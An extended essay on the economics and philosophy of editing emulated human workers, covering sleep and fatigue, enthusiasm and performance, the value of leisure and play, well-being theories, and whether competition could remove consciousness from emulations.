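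Studies of a few families suggest that the need for sleep can vary. In 2009, Ying He and colleagues reported a mutation in the *DEC2* gene in a mother and daughter who slept about six and a quarter hours a night, compared with about eight for relatives without it. Mice with the mutation also slept less. In 2025, another team linked natural short sleep to a mutation in the *SIK3* gene, and mice with that mutation slept about half an hour less a day. But when Weedon and colleagues (2022) looked for reported short-sleep variants and other sleep mutations in data on 191,929 people, none of those they could test was associated with extremely short sleep or extreme sleep timing. The mutations may shorten sleep only in combination with other genes, or something else may explain these families' short sleep.

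This evidence is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a worker who needs less sleep, but it does not show that the change has no drawbacks. Natural short sleepers say they feel well, but Van Dongen's participants felt better than they performed. An employer of emulations could find out whether one short sleeper is unimpaired by scanning that person and testing copies for years of subjective time. If the person passed, the employer could make more copies without any edit. If hardware costs 1 unit an hour, someone who works 12 hours a day and turns an hour and three-quarters of saved sleep into work would lower the break-even wage from 2 units an hour to about 1.75, or by 13%.

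### Whether people who enjoy their work do it better

At a subsistence wage, loving the work makes a worker cheaper only if the worker then does more work or does it better. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined forty years of research on whether people who do a task for its own sake perform better at it. It covered 212,468 people in 183 independent samples from schools, workplaces and sport, though more than half of the people came from one study.

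The overall correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance, corrected for measurement error, was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.35 for the quality of work and 0.26 for the quantity. The quality figure is less certain because it comes from 34 samples with 8,926 people. Cerasoli and his co-authors found that intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than financial incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity.

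These differences are useful but modest. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in motivation account for about 7% of the variation in performance. If both traits follow a bell curve, an employer who chose the one person in a thousand who most loved the work would on average get someone 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in love of the work, but less than 0.9 above it in performance. An employer who chose directly by performance would get someone 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance. Owners who can test copies thoroughly would therefore have little reason to use enthusiasm as a guide to ability.

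They might still want to edit an able worker to be more enthusiastic, but how much that would improve the work depends on what causes the correlation. Cerasoli and colleagues think that enjoyment improves performance, but they accept that the influence probably runs both ways. People tend to like what they are good at. If that explains much of the correlation, an accountant edited to love accounting would be happier but not much better at it.

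The correlation was also weaker when rewards depended directly on performance (0.30) than when they depended on it only indirectly (0.45). An emulation that stops running when it cannot sell enough work has a very direct incentive. An emulation paid by the page may therefore gain less from love of the job than a salaried one whose firm pays its bills for a year regardless of output.

### When devotion gets in the way

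People who love their work generally seem to be doing well. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 studies of people who see their work as a calling, meaning an end in itself and often a duty. A stronger calling went with more engagement at work (a correlation of 0.49), more job satisfaction (0.46) and less strain, including burnout, anxiety and poor sleep (−0.23). This supports Hanson's expectation that devoted workers could live well. But the results for strain varied so much between studies that a calling probably goes with more strain in some settings. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether the calling or the well-being came first.

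Very strong devotion to work may, however, interfere with rest. Dobrow and colleagues describe research in which people with very strong callings come to experience work as an addiction. Some had trouble letting go of work in the evening, slept worse and had less energy the next morning. An emulation with the same trouble would need more rest or would start the next day tired.

Psychologists use "engagement" for energy and absorption in work, and "workaholism" for a compulsion to work excessively. Akihito Shimazu and Wilmar Schaufeli (2009) measured both in 776 employees of a Japanese company and found that they overlapped only weakly. Engaged employees reported better health, more satisfying lives and better performance, while workaholic employees reported the reverse. The employees rated themselves, so gloomy people may have underrated their own work. If the distinction holds, Hanson's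 "workaholics" could be two different kinds of mind. An employer trying to create the engaged kind, which it would profit from, might make the wrong edit and get the compulsive kind.

Even below that extreme, Hochwarter, Jordan and colleagues (2022) found in *Losing the benefits of work passion?* that moderate passion for work may offer little advantage over low passion and may even do harm. This suggests that a technician who made half the edit could not count on half the benefit.

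Devoted workers can also be hard to manage. Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson studied zookeepers, many of whom feel strongly called to their work. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson says such people feel "moral outrage" when they disagree with their managers and are less flexible about change. A zookeeper who fights a cut to the animals' care may well be right, but the zoo's owner still has to deal with the dispute. An emulated accountant who loved accuracy might likewise refuse to send a rough estimate even when the client needed nothing more.

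### What people give up for work they love

Comparing salaries between people is a poor way to learn how much pay they will give up for interesting work, because the most able people often get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before accepting one. Jobs that let the biologist take more part in science paid less, including among offers from outside universities. He found this pattern only when he compared offers made to the same person.

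Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, explains that two effects could influence scientists' pay. Scientists who enjoy research will accept less money to do it, which Stern calls the preference effect. Firms that let their staff take part in science may also become more productive and share some of the gain through higher pay, which Stern calls the productivity effect. Stern's negative result suggests that the preference effect was stronger for these biologists.

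An emulation earning a break-even wage has no pay to give up, so the preference effect would matter most in emulated jobs that still paid more than that.

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then tested their findings with a survey across 157 zoos. Keepers with a stronger calling were more willing to sacrifice personal time and comfort as well as pay. An emulation at subsistence could still give up personal time. If it worked unpaid during hours it would otherwise have spent at leisure, and did not tire, its employer would get more work from the same hardware.

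Thompson suggests that managers may pay devoted zookeepers less because they know those keepers will not quit. If he is right, an employer could gain from an edit that made workers love their work, even if it did not change the work itself. Suppose an accountant breaks even on pay of 2 units an hour, and her firm pays her 2.5 to keep her from leaving for a rival. Once she loves this particular job too much to leave, the firm can cut her pay to 2 and keep the difference. The edit would move money from the worker to her employer without making anything cheaper to produce.

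However, a sense of calling sometimes goes with higher pay. *Factors Affecting the Vocational Calling of Laboratory Animal Care and Research Employees* reports a survey in which 44% of respondents saw their work as at least partly a calling. Those who did tended to earn more, although the link was statistically significant only among technicians. Respondents in higher positions were also more likely to feel called. Promotion may have brought them better pay and work that was easier to love, or devotion may have helped them win promotion. If either explanation is right, the findings on zookeepers would be a poor guide to jobs with a career ladder.

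Other people's attitudes could make it easier to take advantage of devoted workers. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, ran seven studies and a meta-analysis on how people judge poor treatment at work. Participants thought it more legitimate to ask workers to do unpaid overtime, or demeaning tasks outside their jobs, if they believed the workers were passionate about their work. Part of the explanation was that participants assumed passionate workers would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward. Participants also assumed that exploited workers must be passionate. The effect was strongest among people who believed that the world is just.

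These experiments measured opinions, so they do not show that passionate workers earn less. They matter for emulations because the public and the courts would have to decide which treatment to tolerate. A work-loving edit would make the two assumptions true, since an edited accountant would volunteer for a sixteenth hour and find it rewarding. The reverse inference is more troubling, because people who saw emulations working 16 hours a day might conclude that they all loved it, including unedited ones that hated it.

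### Which edits a market would reward

The evidence on hours and sleep suggests that a market would pay far more to remove fatigue than to add love of the work. In the munitions example, an edit that let an emulation work 112 hours a week at its fresh rate halved the cost of its output. Suppose that one standard deviation of performance among workers is worth 20% of average output, and that the whole 0.26 correlation between enthusiasm and performance is causal. Making a worker one standard deviation more enthusiastic would then raise their output by about 5%. That could matter to an emulation that earns little more than its hardware costs, but the figure depends on the most favourable reading of the research.

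Eliminating fatigue, the most valuable edit, might also be the hardest to make. Nobody has done it in humans without drawbacks, and a technician who only hid the fatigue would get a worker who made more mistakes without noticing them. Love of the work may be easier to produce, because people already feel it and an employer can copy them while they do.

In jobs where the employer can count the output, such as routine translation or bookkeeping, pay by results provides much of the motivation that enthusiasm would, and using rested short-lived copies avoids most of the fatigue. A willing worker would be almost as good in these jobs as one who loves the work. Enthusiasm should add more to research, design or delicate negotiation, where quality matters more than quantity and rewards depend only loosely on each day's work. Many of these jobs also need one mind to remember weeks of earlier work,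 so rest costs employers the most there too. The pressure to edit workers to love work and to need less rest would therefore fall mainly on the same people, who might be a small part of the labour force and do some of its most important jobs.

Too much devotion could also do the most damage in those jobs. A scientist who loved her theory might keep testing it after the results no longer supported it, and a negotiator who loved bargaining might let a good offer lapse. An auditor who loved auditing might keep searching for errors that weren't worth finding. For such work, an employer would want minds that care about the result and can stop, change course or hand over the task when told to.

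An employer who could specify an edit in detail might therefore ask for keen interest in each new task and no attachment to past ones. Zookeepers with a strong calling are nearly the opposite, since they care about particular animals and argue with anyone who neglects them. Hanson is right that research on today's productive people gives little support to Caplan's picture of docile emulations. But employers have never been able to specify enthusiasm without the stubbornness that often comes with it, so evidence about which humans do well at work cannot show how well a mind edited to have only the enthusiasm would do.

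## What leisure and play do for a worker and what they are worth

An employer that could specify enthusiasm in such detail would also have to decide how much time to leave its workers for friends, games and daydreaming. At subsistence wages, it would pay for that time only if leisure improved their work. Experiments can help show whether it does, but not whether an emulation loses anything when she swaps her leisure for work she enjoys just as much. She might lose a great deal even if leisure did nothing for her output.

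### Why Hanson expects play to last

In *Play Will Persist*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that foragers and farmers lived near subsistence and still had plenty of music, sport, teasing and stories. Many animals also play, despite the energy it takes and the danger. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily energy on it. The biologist Harcourt watched sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just before. Hanson infers that play must bring large benefits to outweigh these drawbacks. It lets animals practise skills and discover new ones, and people also use it to build trust, settle status and hint at things they would rather not say outright. Emulations would need to do all of this, so he has little doubt that they would play nearly as much as humans have, at least early in their era.

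The research Hanson quotes also gives some reasons for doubt. Several groups of animals lost play as they evolved, and the species that play tend to have enough food. Hanson says that play stops for long periods in animals and people who are starving or very stressed. An emulation who was always a few days from eviction might be that stressed for most of her life. The seal evidence and the energy figures also come from young animals, whereas most emulations would begin as adults.

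### Breaks and new ideas

Better evidence on adults comes from experiments in which people set an unsolved problem aside and return to it later. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results and found that breaks help, especially with divergent tasks such as listing unusual uses for a brick. People who had worked on a problem for longer before the break gained more. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 52 studies and found an average gain of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 65% of those who did not.

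These breaks are usually short, and they need not be leisure. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit, but that on one type of word problem, an easy task helped more than rest. Liu and colleagues found about the same benefit whether the task was hard or easy. An employer might therefore have a stuck researcher process simple invoices for an hour instead of giving her an afternoon with her friends.

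Daydreaming might explain the benefit, but the evidence conflicts. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Benjamin Baird and colleagues gave people a hard task, an easy task, quiet rest or no break, and only those given the easy task improved. The researchers suggested that an easy task leaves the mind free to wander. FORRT's *Inspired by Distraction*, a record of attempts to repeat that experiment, lists one failed attempt, in which two studies of 443 people in total found no sign that mind wandering helped. But in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (2025), McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan had people write two short stories ten minutes apart and found that those whose minds wandered more in between improved more.

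Another explanation is that a break helps people forget a wrong approach. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, since breaks helped most when the problem came with misleading cues. If forgetting is what matters, an employer could help a stuck emulated engineer more quickly by starting a copy of her saved just after she had read the problem. The copy would have no memory of the bad idea.

For ordinary tasks, short breaks improve how people feel more reliably than what they produce. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples of students and employees, 2,335 people in all, who took breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks raised energy and reduced fatigue, each by about a third of a standard deviation. The gain in performance was half that size and could have been due to chance. Creative tasks showed a gain of 0.38 standard deviations, but from only three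 studies, while nine studies of demanding mental tasks showed none. Longer breaks improved performance more, so ten minutes may be too short to recover from hard thinking.

### Evenings without work

Research on evenings is closer to ordinary leisure. Psychologists call not thinking about the job after hours "detachment." *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) combined 91 samples totaling 38,124 employees. People who detached more were less tired (a correlation of −0.42) and slept better (0.30). They did their main tasks only slightly better (0.09), and they scored slightly lower on creativity (−0.11) and on behaviors such as helping colleagues and showing initiative (−0.13). The last three figures come from five to eight samples each.

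The studies cannot show whether thinking about work after hours gives people good ideas, or whether people with good ideas find it hard to stop thinking about them. Either way, the figures give an employer little reason to pay for more evenings off than workers need to recover.

A mind that loved its work might not need to detach from it to recover. In studies of unpleasant thoughts about work, people who had fewer of them in the evening were in a better mood (0.38), but studies of pleasant thoughts found almost no link (−0.02). The harm may come from worrying about work rather than from thinking about it. An accountant who thinks fondly of tomorrow's ledgers could perhaps still recover that evening, although research on strong callings suggests that some devoted people sleep badly.

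### Whether an adult copy still needs play

The strongest evidence that minds need play comes from young rats. Researchers typically keep a rat alone during the three weeks when it would play most, return it to company, and test it as an adult. The review *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (2025) describes a test in which the choice that earns a reward keeps changing. Rats deprived of play relied on a simpler strategy and made less use of feedback. Isolation deprives a rat of more than play, but an hour of play a day during the isolation partly prevented these effects, which suggests that the lack of play contributed to them. Yet the deprived rats earned about as many rewards as the others in that test.

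Other experiments give mixed results on how much harm the loss of play does. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023) reports that as little as two weeks without play left males less sexually active for weeks or months, even if they had other social contact. Females showed almost no lasting effects. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* describes the effects of three weeks of isolation as modest.

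Even if the harm is large, we can learn little from these experiments about an emulation scanned at 35. She played as a child, and every copy of her has the brain that resulted. The rat studies therefore give employers a reason to scan people who had good childhoods and to let emulated children play, but no reason to let an adult copy play cards.

Adult play may have other uses. Rats still play fight as adults, though less often, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*. An emulation also keeps learning, and if she works for thirty subjective years in trades that keep changing, she may occasionally need to experiment freely, as a child does. Her employer could let one copy do this and then replace the others with copies of that one.

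### One playful copy for a million workers

Ideas are easy to share, so it is harder to justify giving every worker leisure as a way to produce them. Suppose a firm runs a million emulations, each on hardware that costs 1 unit an hour, and 16,000 hours of play a day would produce all the new ideas it can use. A thousand copies could supply those hours by playing for all 16 of their waking hours. Running them around the clock would cost 24,000 units a day, a thousandth of the firm's hardware bill. If the play were divided equally among the million workers, each would get less than a minute a day.

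Sio and Ormerod's finding about preparation suggests that people need to have struggled with a problem before a break will help them solve it. So a firm could copy an engineer who is already stuck on a problem, give the copy the afternoon off, and send any solution to everyone else who is stuck on it. This works best when everyone faces the same problem. If a million lawyers are working on a million different disputes, an idea about one case may be no use in the others.

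Trust is also hard to delegate, since a third person's leisure does not build trust between two negotiators. Copying is again a partial substitute. A firm could send a team of five on a month's holiday together, save all five, and run as many copies of the team as it liked, each with memories of the holiday.

The evidence suggests that a competitive economy would keep some play for a few researchers, newly formed teams and minds learning a trade. It does not support Hanson's expectation that ordinary workers would play nearly as much as humans do now. Most of them might have memories of play but no time to play.

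### Two equally happy engineers

Ana and Bea are copies of one engineer, and both are awake for sixteen hours a day. Ana designs pumps for twelve of them and spends the other four seeing friends, playing chess or doing nothing in particular. A technician has edited Bea so that she designs pumps for all sixteen and wants nothing else. In this example, the two are equally happy at every moment and will live equally long. Philosophers disagree about whether Bea's life is worse because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

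A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain count, must say that Bea has lost nothing, and can add only that her happiness is less secure. If the market for pumps collapses, Ana will still have her friends, while Bea will have nothing she enjoys. That is a reason to insure Bea or edit her again, but only if her job is at risk.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Bea wants only to design pumps, and that is what she does. But Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it matters how a theory counts desires. He imagines giving someone a lifetime's free supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but causes a powerful craving for another dose every morning. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the addict benefits each morning, which is hard to believe. Parfit suggests asking instead which whole life the person would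 prefer, and most people would prefer the one without the drug.

Bea's edit resembles the drug, except that she enjoys satisfying her craving. Under the simple count, a technician could improve her life just by making her want pumps more. Under Parfit's alternative, the answer depends on whether one asks the engineer before the edit, who might have chosen Ana's life, or Bea, who would choose her own. To say that Bea lost something, a desire theorist has to give weight to what the engineer wanted before the edit, such as to keep caring about her friends.

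Objective-list theories hold that some things make a life better whether or not the person wants them. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists play and friendship, along with knowledge and the experience of beauty. Many other lists include achievement. Bea has given up play and friendship and gained more achievement, so whether she is worse off overall depends on how these goods combine.

Suppose, for illustration, that each good adds the square root of the daily hours spent on it, so that the first hour adds more than the twelfth. Ana spends twelve hours on achievement, two on friendship and two on games, and scores about 6.3. Bea spends all sixteen on achievement and scores 4. If value rose in proportion to hours, both would score 16. So to show that Bea is worse off, the theory needs both a list of goods and the claim that a little of several goods is worth more than a lot of one.

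If that claim is right, small amounts of leisure matter a lot. With fifteen minutes a day for friends and fifteen for chess, Bea would score about 4.9 and close two-fifths of the gap, while her break-even wage would rise by only 3%. But fifteen minutes may be too little for a real friendship, and she might struggle to earn even 3% more if her rivals took no leisure.

Idleness rarely appears on such lists. Its defenders usually mean something else, as Aristotle did when he said that people are busy in order to have leisure. An idle hour gives someone a chance to ask whether the busy hours are worth it. Bea has no idle hours, and if she had one, she would probably spend it thinking about pumps instead of asking that question.

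A weakness of the comparison is that readers who feel sorry for Bea may be failing to imagine that she is as happy as Ana, because working on pumps sixteen hours a day would bore the readers themselves. The stipulation that Bea is equally happy means she isn't bored, but this is hard to keep in mind.

### Whether beloved work becomes play

A defender of the edit could reply that Bea has lost no play, since she does what she most enjoys all day, and perhaps that is what play is. The philosopher Bernard Suits offers a way to test this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

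His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. Golfers try to get a ball into a hole, a goal they could describe without mentioning the game. They use only the means the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball by hand. The players accept those rules because without them there would be no golf. Suits calls this acceptance the "lusory attitude", from the Latin for play.

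Bea's work is not a game, however much she loves it. It has a suitable goal, a pump that moves a set amount of water at a set pressure. She may also do it voluntarily, since after the edit she would do it even with a secure income. But no rule stops her from using the most efficient means. She uses the fastest software she can get, and her obstacles are friction, the price of steel and the client's deadline. She puts up with them because the client needs a pump and she needs to pay for her hardware.

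Competition also discourages her from turning her work into a game. Playing a game means using less efficient means than one could, and an engineer who did her sums by hand for the challenge would charge more per pump than one who didn't. She could play only where the handicap didn't raise her price, perhaps by racing a colleague to find the flaw in a drawing.

A worker can need the money and still be playing. Professional golfers have bills too, and *Grasshopper Theology* notes that Suits requires the lusory attitude only "among any other reasons for participating". The golfer's obstacles are still unnecessary, and spectators pay to watch people overcome them. An emulation who played chess for an audience could also be playing, and so might some of the firm's thousand idea-seekers. If Steve Petersen's launderer ran out of work and someone gave her needlessly dirty clothes, as he thinks we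 should, she would be playing a game for the first time.

Suits's definition covers only games, and much leisure, like gossiping or floating on a lake, has no rules. In "Words on Play" (1977), he describes play in general as, roughly, taking resources that usually serve some further purpose and using them for a while on something done for its own sake. Bea always uses her time for its usual purpose, so she does not play in this sense either.

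But it may not matter much that Bea's work isn't play. In "Games and the Good" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that much of the value of games lies in achieving something difficult. Bea's work is difficult too, and it also provides someone with a pump. On Hurka's account, she still lacks one good that players have, the love of difficulty for its own sake, but an edit could perhaps supply it.

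### A parochial taste?

Humans like banter and ball games because of the animals they evolved from. An octopus lives mostly alone, and few people think its life is worse for having no friends. A mind built differently might find it odd that humans want to spend their evenings playing ball games. If so, a human who pities Bea is judging her by human standards that don't apply to her.

The argument is weaker for Bea because, unlike Petersen's robots, she began as a copy of a human. After enough edits she might need friends as little as the octopus does, but someone would then have to justify those edits.

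People also admire some lives devoted almost entirely to one pursuit. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no settled home and few possessions, and by reputation worked nineteen hours a day into old age. Hardly anyone thinks he should have taken up a hobby. But he also wrote papers with about 500 other people and stayed in many of their houses, so his work was full of friendship. Bea could have something similar if her job let her argue about pumps with other engineers who loved them, but a copy that checks drawings alone for two hours and then ends could not. Whether a life of work is impoverished therefore depends partly on the work, which an employer chooses for its own reasons.

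### When everyone makes the same trade

Erdős could live as he did because other people cooked for him, put him up in their spare rooms and knew when to send him to bed. Somebody who thinks Bea's life is as good as Ana's can be glad that one Bea adds variety to the world, and may still regret a world in which everyone is Bea.

Some of that regret concerns losses to particular people, because friendship and many games need partners. If a football club has forty members and needs twenty-two for a match, eighteen can edit away their love of football without stopping anyone's game. When a nineteenth does the same, the remaining twenty-one can no longer play a match. None of the nineteen intended this, and each could truthfully say that her own edit did little harm to anyone.

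A uniform population would also know less about what it had given up. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living" partly because people learn which lives are good by watching others try them. If every engineer had Bea's tastes, nobody would be left who had experienced both her kind of life and Ana's, still felt drawn to each, and could compare them.

Theories of well-being do not account for the rest of the regret, because they assess only how well each life goes, not whether lives differ. If Bea's life is as good as Ana's, a million Beas have as much well-being as a mixed population of a million. Someone who still prefers the mixed population must think, as a hedonist would not, that variety has value apart from what it does for anyone. People sometimes think this about species or languages.

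Copying workers reduces variety even if nobody edits them. A million copies of Ana would all enjoy chess with their friends, but a world with a thousand clans, each copied from one person, would have only about a thousand starting points for taste and humour. Editing every clan towards the same love of work would reduce that variety further.

An emulation economy could store unedited minds fairly cheaply, so that the ability to play football or tell a joke would not be lost permanently. Somebody could run those minds again if the world grew richer or people reconsidered, but until then nobody would be playing.

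## Whether competition would remove consciousness

A million copies of Bea would never play, but each would still enjoy designing pumps. Bostrom also describes a future in which the work goes on and nobody experiences anything. Being conscious, in this sense, means having experiences of any kind, such as tasting coffee, feeling bored or taking pleasure in a tidy ledger. Competition would edit consciousness out of emulated workers only if three things were true:

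- Something without experiences can do the same work.
- It costs less to run.
- Engineers can get to it from a human mind by small changes, each of which pays for itself.

The last condition matters because engineers could copy a mind long before they understood it. Suppose a redesigned mind with no experiences would be 30% cheaper, but every intermediate version made too many mistakes for its work to sell. Engineers who could only try small changes and keep the profitable ones would never reach the cheaper design.

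### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Competition could remove consciousness from emulated workers only if they were conscious to begin with. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a faithful software copy of a brain would be conscious. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation is the way the state of each part causally depends on the other parts and on outside input. For a brain, he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough.

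He starts by supposing the opposite, that silicon chips could do everything neurons do without producing any experience. In his thought experiment, a man is watching a basketball game with players in bright red and yellow. Surgeons replace his neurons with chips, one by one, until no neurons are left. The man behaves the same throughout, because each chip responds to signals exactly as its neuron did. Yet he had vivid experiences at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end.

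His experience must therefore have either vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron ended it, and Chalmers says no other known law of nature has such a jump. If it faded, then at some point he saw only pale pink while sincerely insisting that the shirts were bright red. He would be conscious and perfectly rational, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience never faded.

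An emulation might use a single processor to update many simulated neurons in turn, rather than one chip per neuron. Chalmers imagines a similar case in which tiny people take over the neurons' jobs. Gradually, fewer people handle more neurons each, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He expects the experience to survive if the pattern of cause and effect does.

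Chalmers offers the fading qualia argument as a case for plausibility, not a proof, and Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, gives one possible reply. The reply assumes that consciousness is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in living tissue, as water is H2O. As chips replace the man's neurons, it eventually becomes unclear whether he still has a brain. At that stage, it is indeterminate whether he has his original vivid experience or none at all, rather than a faded experience of pale pink. So no fully conscious person is badly mistaken about his own experience, and no single neuron makes the difference between consciousness and its absence. This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers reject. Mogensen considers the assumption about brain-wide activity the weakest part of the reply.

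Mogensen shows that someone can consistently hold that consciousness depends on biology, but not that this view is true. If function is enough for consciousness, a faithful emulation is less likely to lack it than any other artificial mind, because copying preserves the relevant organisation.

### What an edit could take away unnoticed

Chalmers's principle covers only minds that keep the original organisation, which an edit changes. That alone is no reason to think an edited worker feels nothing, since learning a language also changes how a brain is organised without removing consciousness. An edit that removed the wish for days off would probably leave the rest of a translator's experience unchanged. But the gradual-replacement argument would no longer apply after a hundred edits that restructured her mind, because it depends on behaviour staying the same at every step. When functioning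 changes too, experience can fade, as it does when people fall asleep.

A client who buys a translated lease would have no reason to notice if the emulated translator had stopped being conscious. The auditors Bostrom imagines could certify her speed and accuracy, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Her own reports would be poor evidence, because she began as a copy of a human who talked about feelings and might keep saying out of habit that she loved her work.

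She might even believe it. Chalmers discusses people with blindness denial, who cannot see but are convinced they can. He sets them aside because their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas the man at the basketball game reasons normally. An edited worker's ability to form beliefs could also be impaired. If an edit damaged both her experience and her ability to judge it, but her translations were still good, neither she nor her employer would have reason to complain.

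Introspection might fail even in a healthy mind. In another of Chalmers's thought experiments, surgeons install a chip as a backup for part of a person's brain, with a switch between the two. If the chip produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make his experience alternate between the colours, yet he would notice nothing. Chalmers thinks this absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it quite possible that introspection would miss a real change if what reaches the front of the brain stayed exactly the same.

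In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact". Before an edit, an emulation copies itself and gives the copy the power to reverse the change if it turns out badly. The copy could easily see if the edited mind no longer wanted to visit its friends. But to find out whether the edited mind still had experiences, the copy would need a theory of which mechanisms produce them, and the main theories disagree.

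### What the main theories imply

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. When the smell of smoke enters the workspace, for example, a person can talk about it, remember where the extinguisher is and decide to leave.

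A workspace is useful because it saves connections. Linking twenty processes directly to one another takes 190 links, but linking each to a common workspace takes only 20. A workspace also lets processes combine in ways that nobody planned. But a job that always uses the same four processes in the same order needs only three links, so a workspace may be a waste of resources there. As a commenter on *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question* points out, modules that communicated only point to point would have no experiences on this theory, but might still make decisions well.

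Some evidence from humans suggests that awareness helps with flexible work. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short silence separated the two, only people who had noticed the connection learned. Jonathan Birch (2020) proposes that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier, including linking events across a gap and quickly reversing a learned rule. But even a very simple program can respond after a half-second delay. The findings concern how human brains do these things, and other designs might do them differently.

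In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. This finding does not show that the model is conscious.

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a pain is conscious only if the mind in some way represents itself as being in pain. An edit that stopped a worker from dwelling on her own state could therefore remove some of her experience. An employer would have reason to be careful with such an edit, though, because an accountant who cannot tell that she is unsure of a figure will not check it.

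If consciousness depends on biology, emulations would never have been conscious. *Only what is alive can be conscious* traces consciousness to living organisms' need to sense how they are faring and act to stay alive. On this view, editing an emulation would not take away any experiences. Consciousness would already have disappeared from the workforce when employers replaced biological people with emulations.

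Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, regardless of what the system computes. Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a basic computer simulating a simple network, and concluded that the two could do the same thing without having the same experience. On this theory, an emulation on ordinary hardware would have little or no experience, however faithful it was. A firm might create or destroy its workers' experience just by moving them to different chips. Since it would choose chips by price, it could make its workers conscious by accident if the cheapest chips happened to be wired like a brain.

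| Theory | Faithful emulation on an ordinary computer | After an edit that removes the wish for leisure | After a redesign that replaces the workspace with direct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organisation, same experience (Chalmers) | Conscious | Probably conscious, but the principle does not settle it | Unsettled |
| Global workspace | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Higher-order | Conscious | Conscious if self-monitoring survives | Depends on whether self-monitoring survives |
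| Biological | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Integrated information | Little or no consciousness | No change | No change on the same chips |

Experiments have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published a test of workspace theory and integrated information theory on 256 people. Some of the results contradicted key predictions of each theory. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* reports that most leading theories focus more on how a system processes information than on what it is made of. That is some reason to take the first three rows of the table seriously, although counting theories is a weak way to choose between them.

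### Work that people do without thinking

People need less awareness for a task once they have practised it. Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser (1976) trained two students to read stories while writing down dictated words. After about six weeks, the students read as fast and understood as much as when they were only reading. They often failed to notice when a run of dictated words all belonged to one category. With further training, they could write down each word's category instead of the word itself without reading more slowly, so the writing was not purely mechanical.

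Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) found that experienced golfers remembered less than beginners did about a putt they had just taken. The experienced golfers remembered more when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter. Practice seems to reduce the need for attention only while conditions stay familiar.

These studies measure what people report or remember, but a golfer might be aware of a putt and forget it a moment later. Poor tests of awareness have also led researchers to exaggerate how much people decide unconsciously. The evidence therefore supports the first condition moderately for routine tasks and only a little for work that keeps changing.

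It gives less support to the third condition. When the students stopped paying attention to the dictation, they were still conscious, because they were following a story. An employer who pays for the hardware would want the dictation without the story, and would have to separate the practised skill from the rest of the mind to get it. Bostrom's uploads who hand their faculties over to modules face the same difficulty. If engineers managed this separation for a routine job, the product would be much like ordinary software, which employers might well have bought already.

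### Whether experience costs anything

Even if a job does not require conscious experience, removing it might not save an employer any money. On most views that tie consciousness to function, experience comes with certain kinds of processing and is not a separate component that uses extra power. An employer could therefore save money only by cutting the processing.

Suppose a workspace takes up a tenth of an emulation's computing. Without it, an accountant who works 12 hours a day could break even at 1.8 units an hour instead of 2. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts sees no reason a company would turn down a worker that did the same job with 10% less processing power. But if losing the workspace made the accountant more than 10% less productive, the company would lose money.

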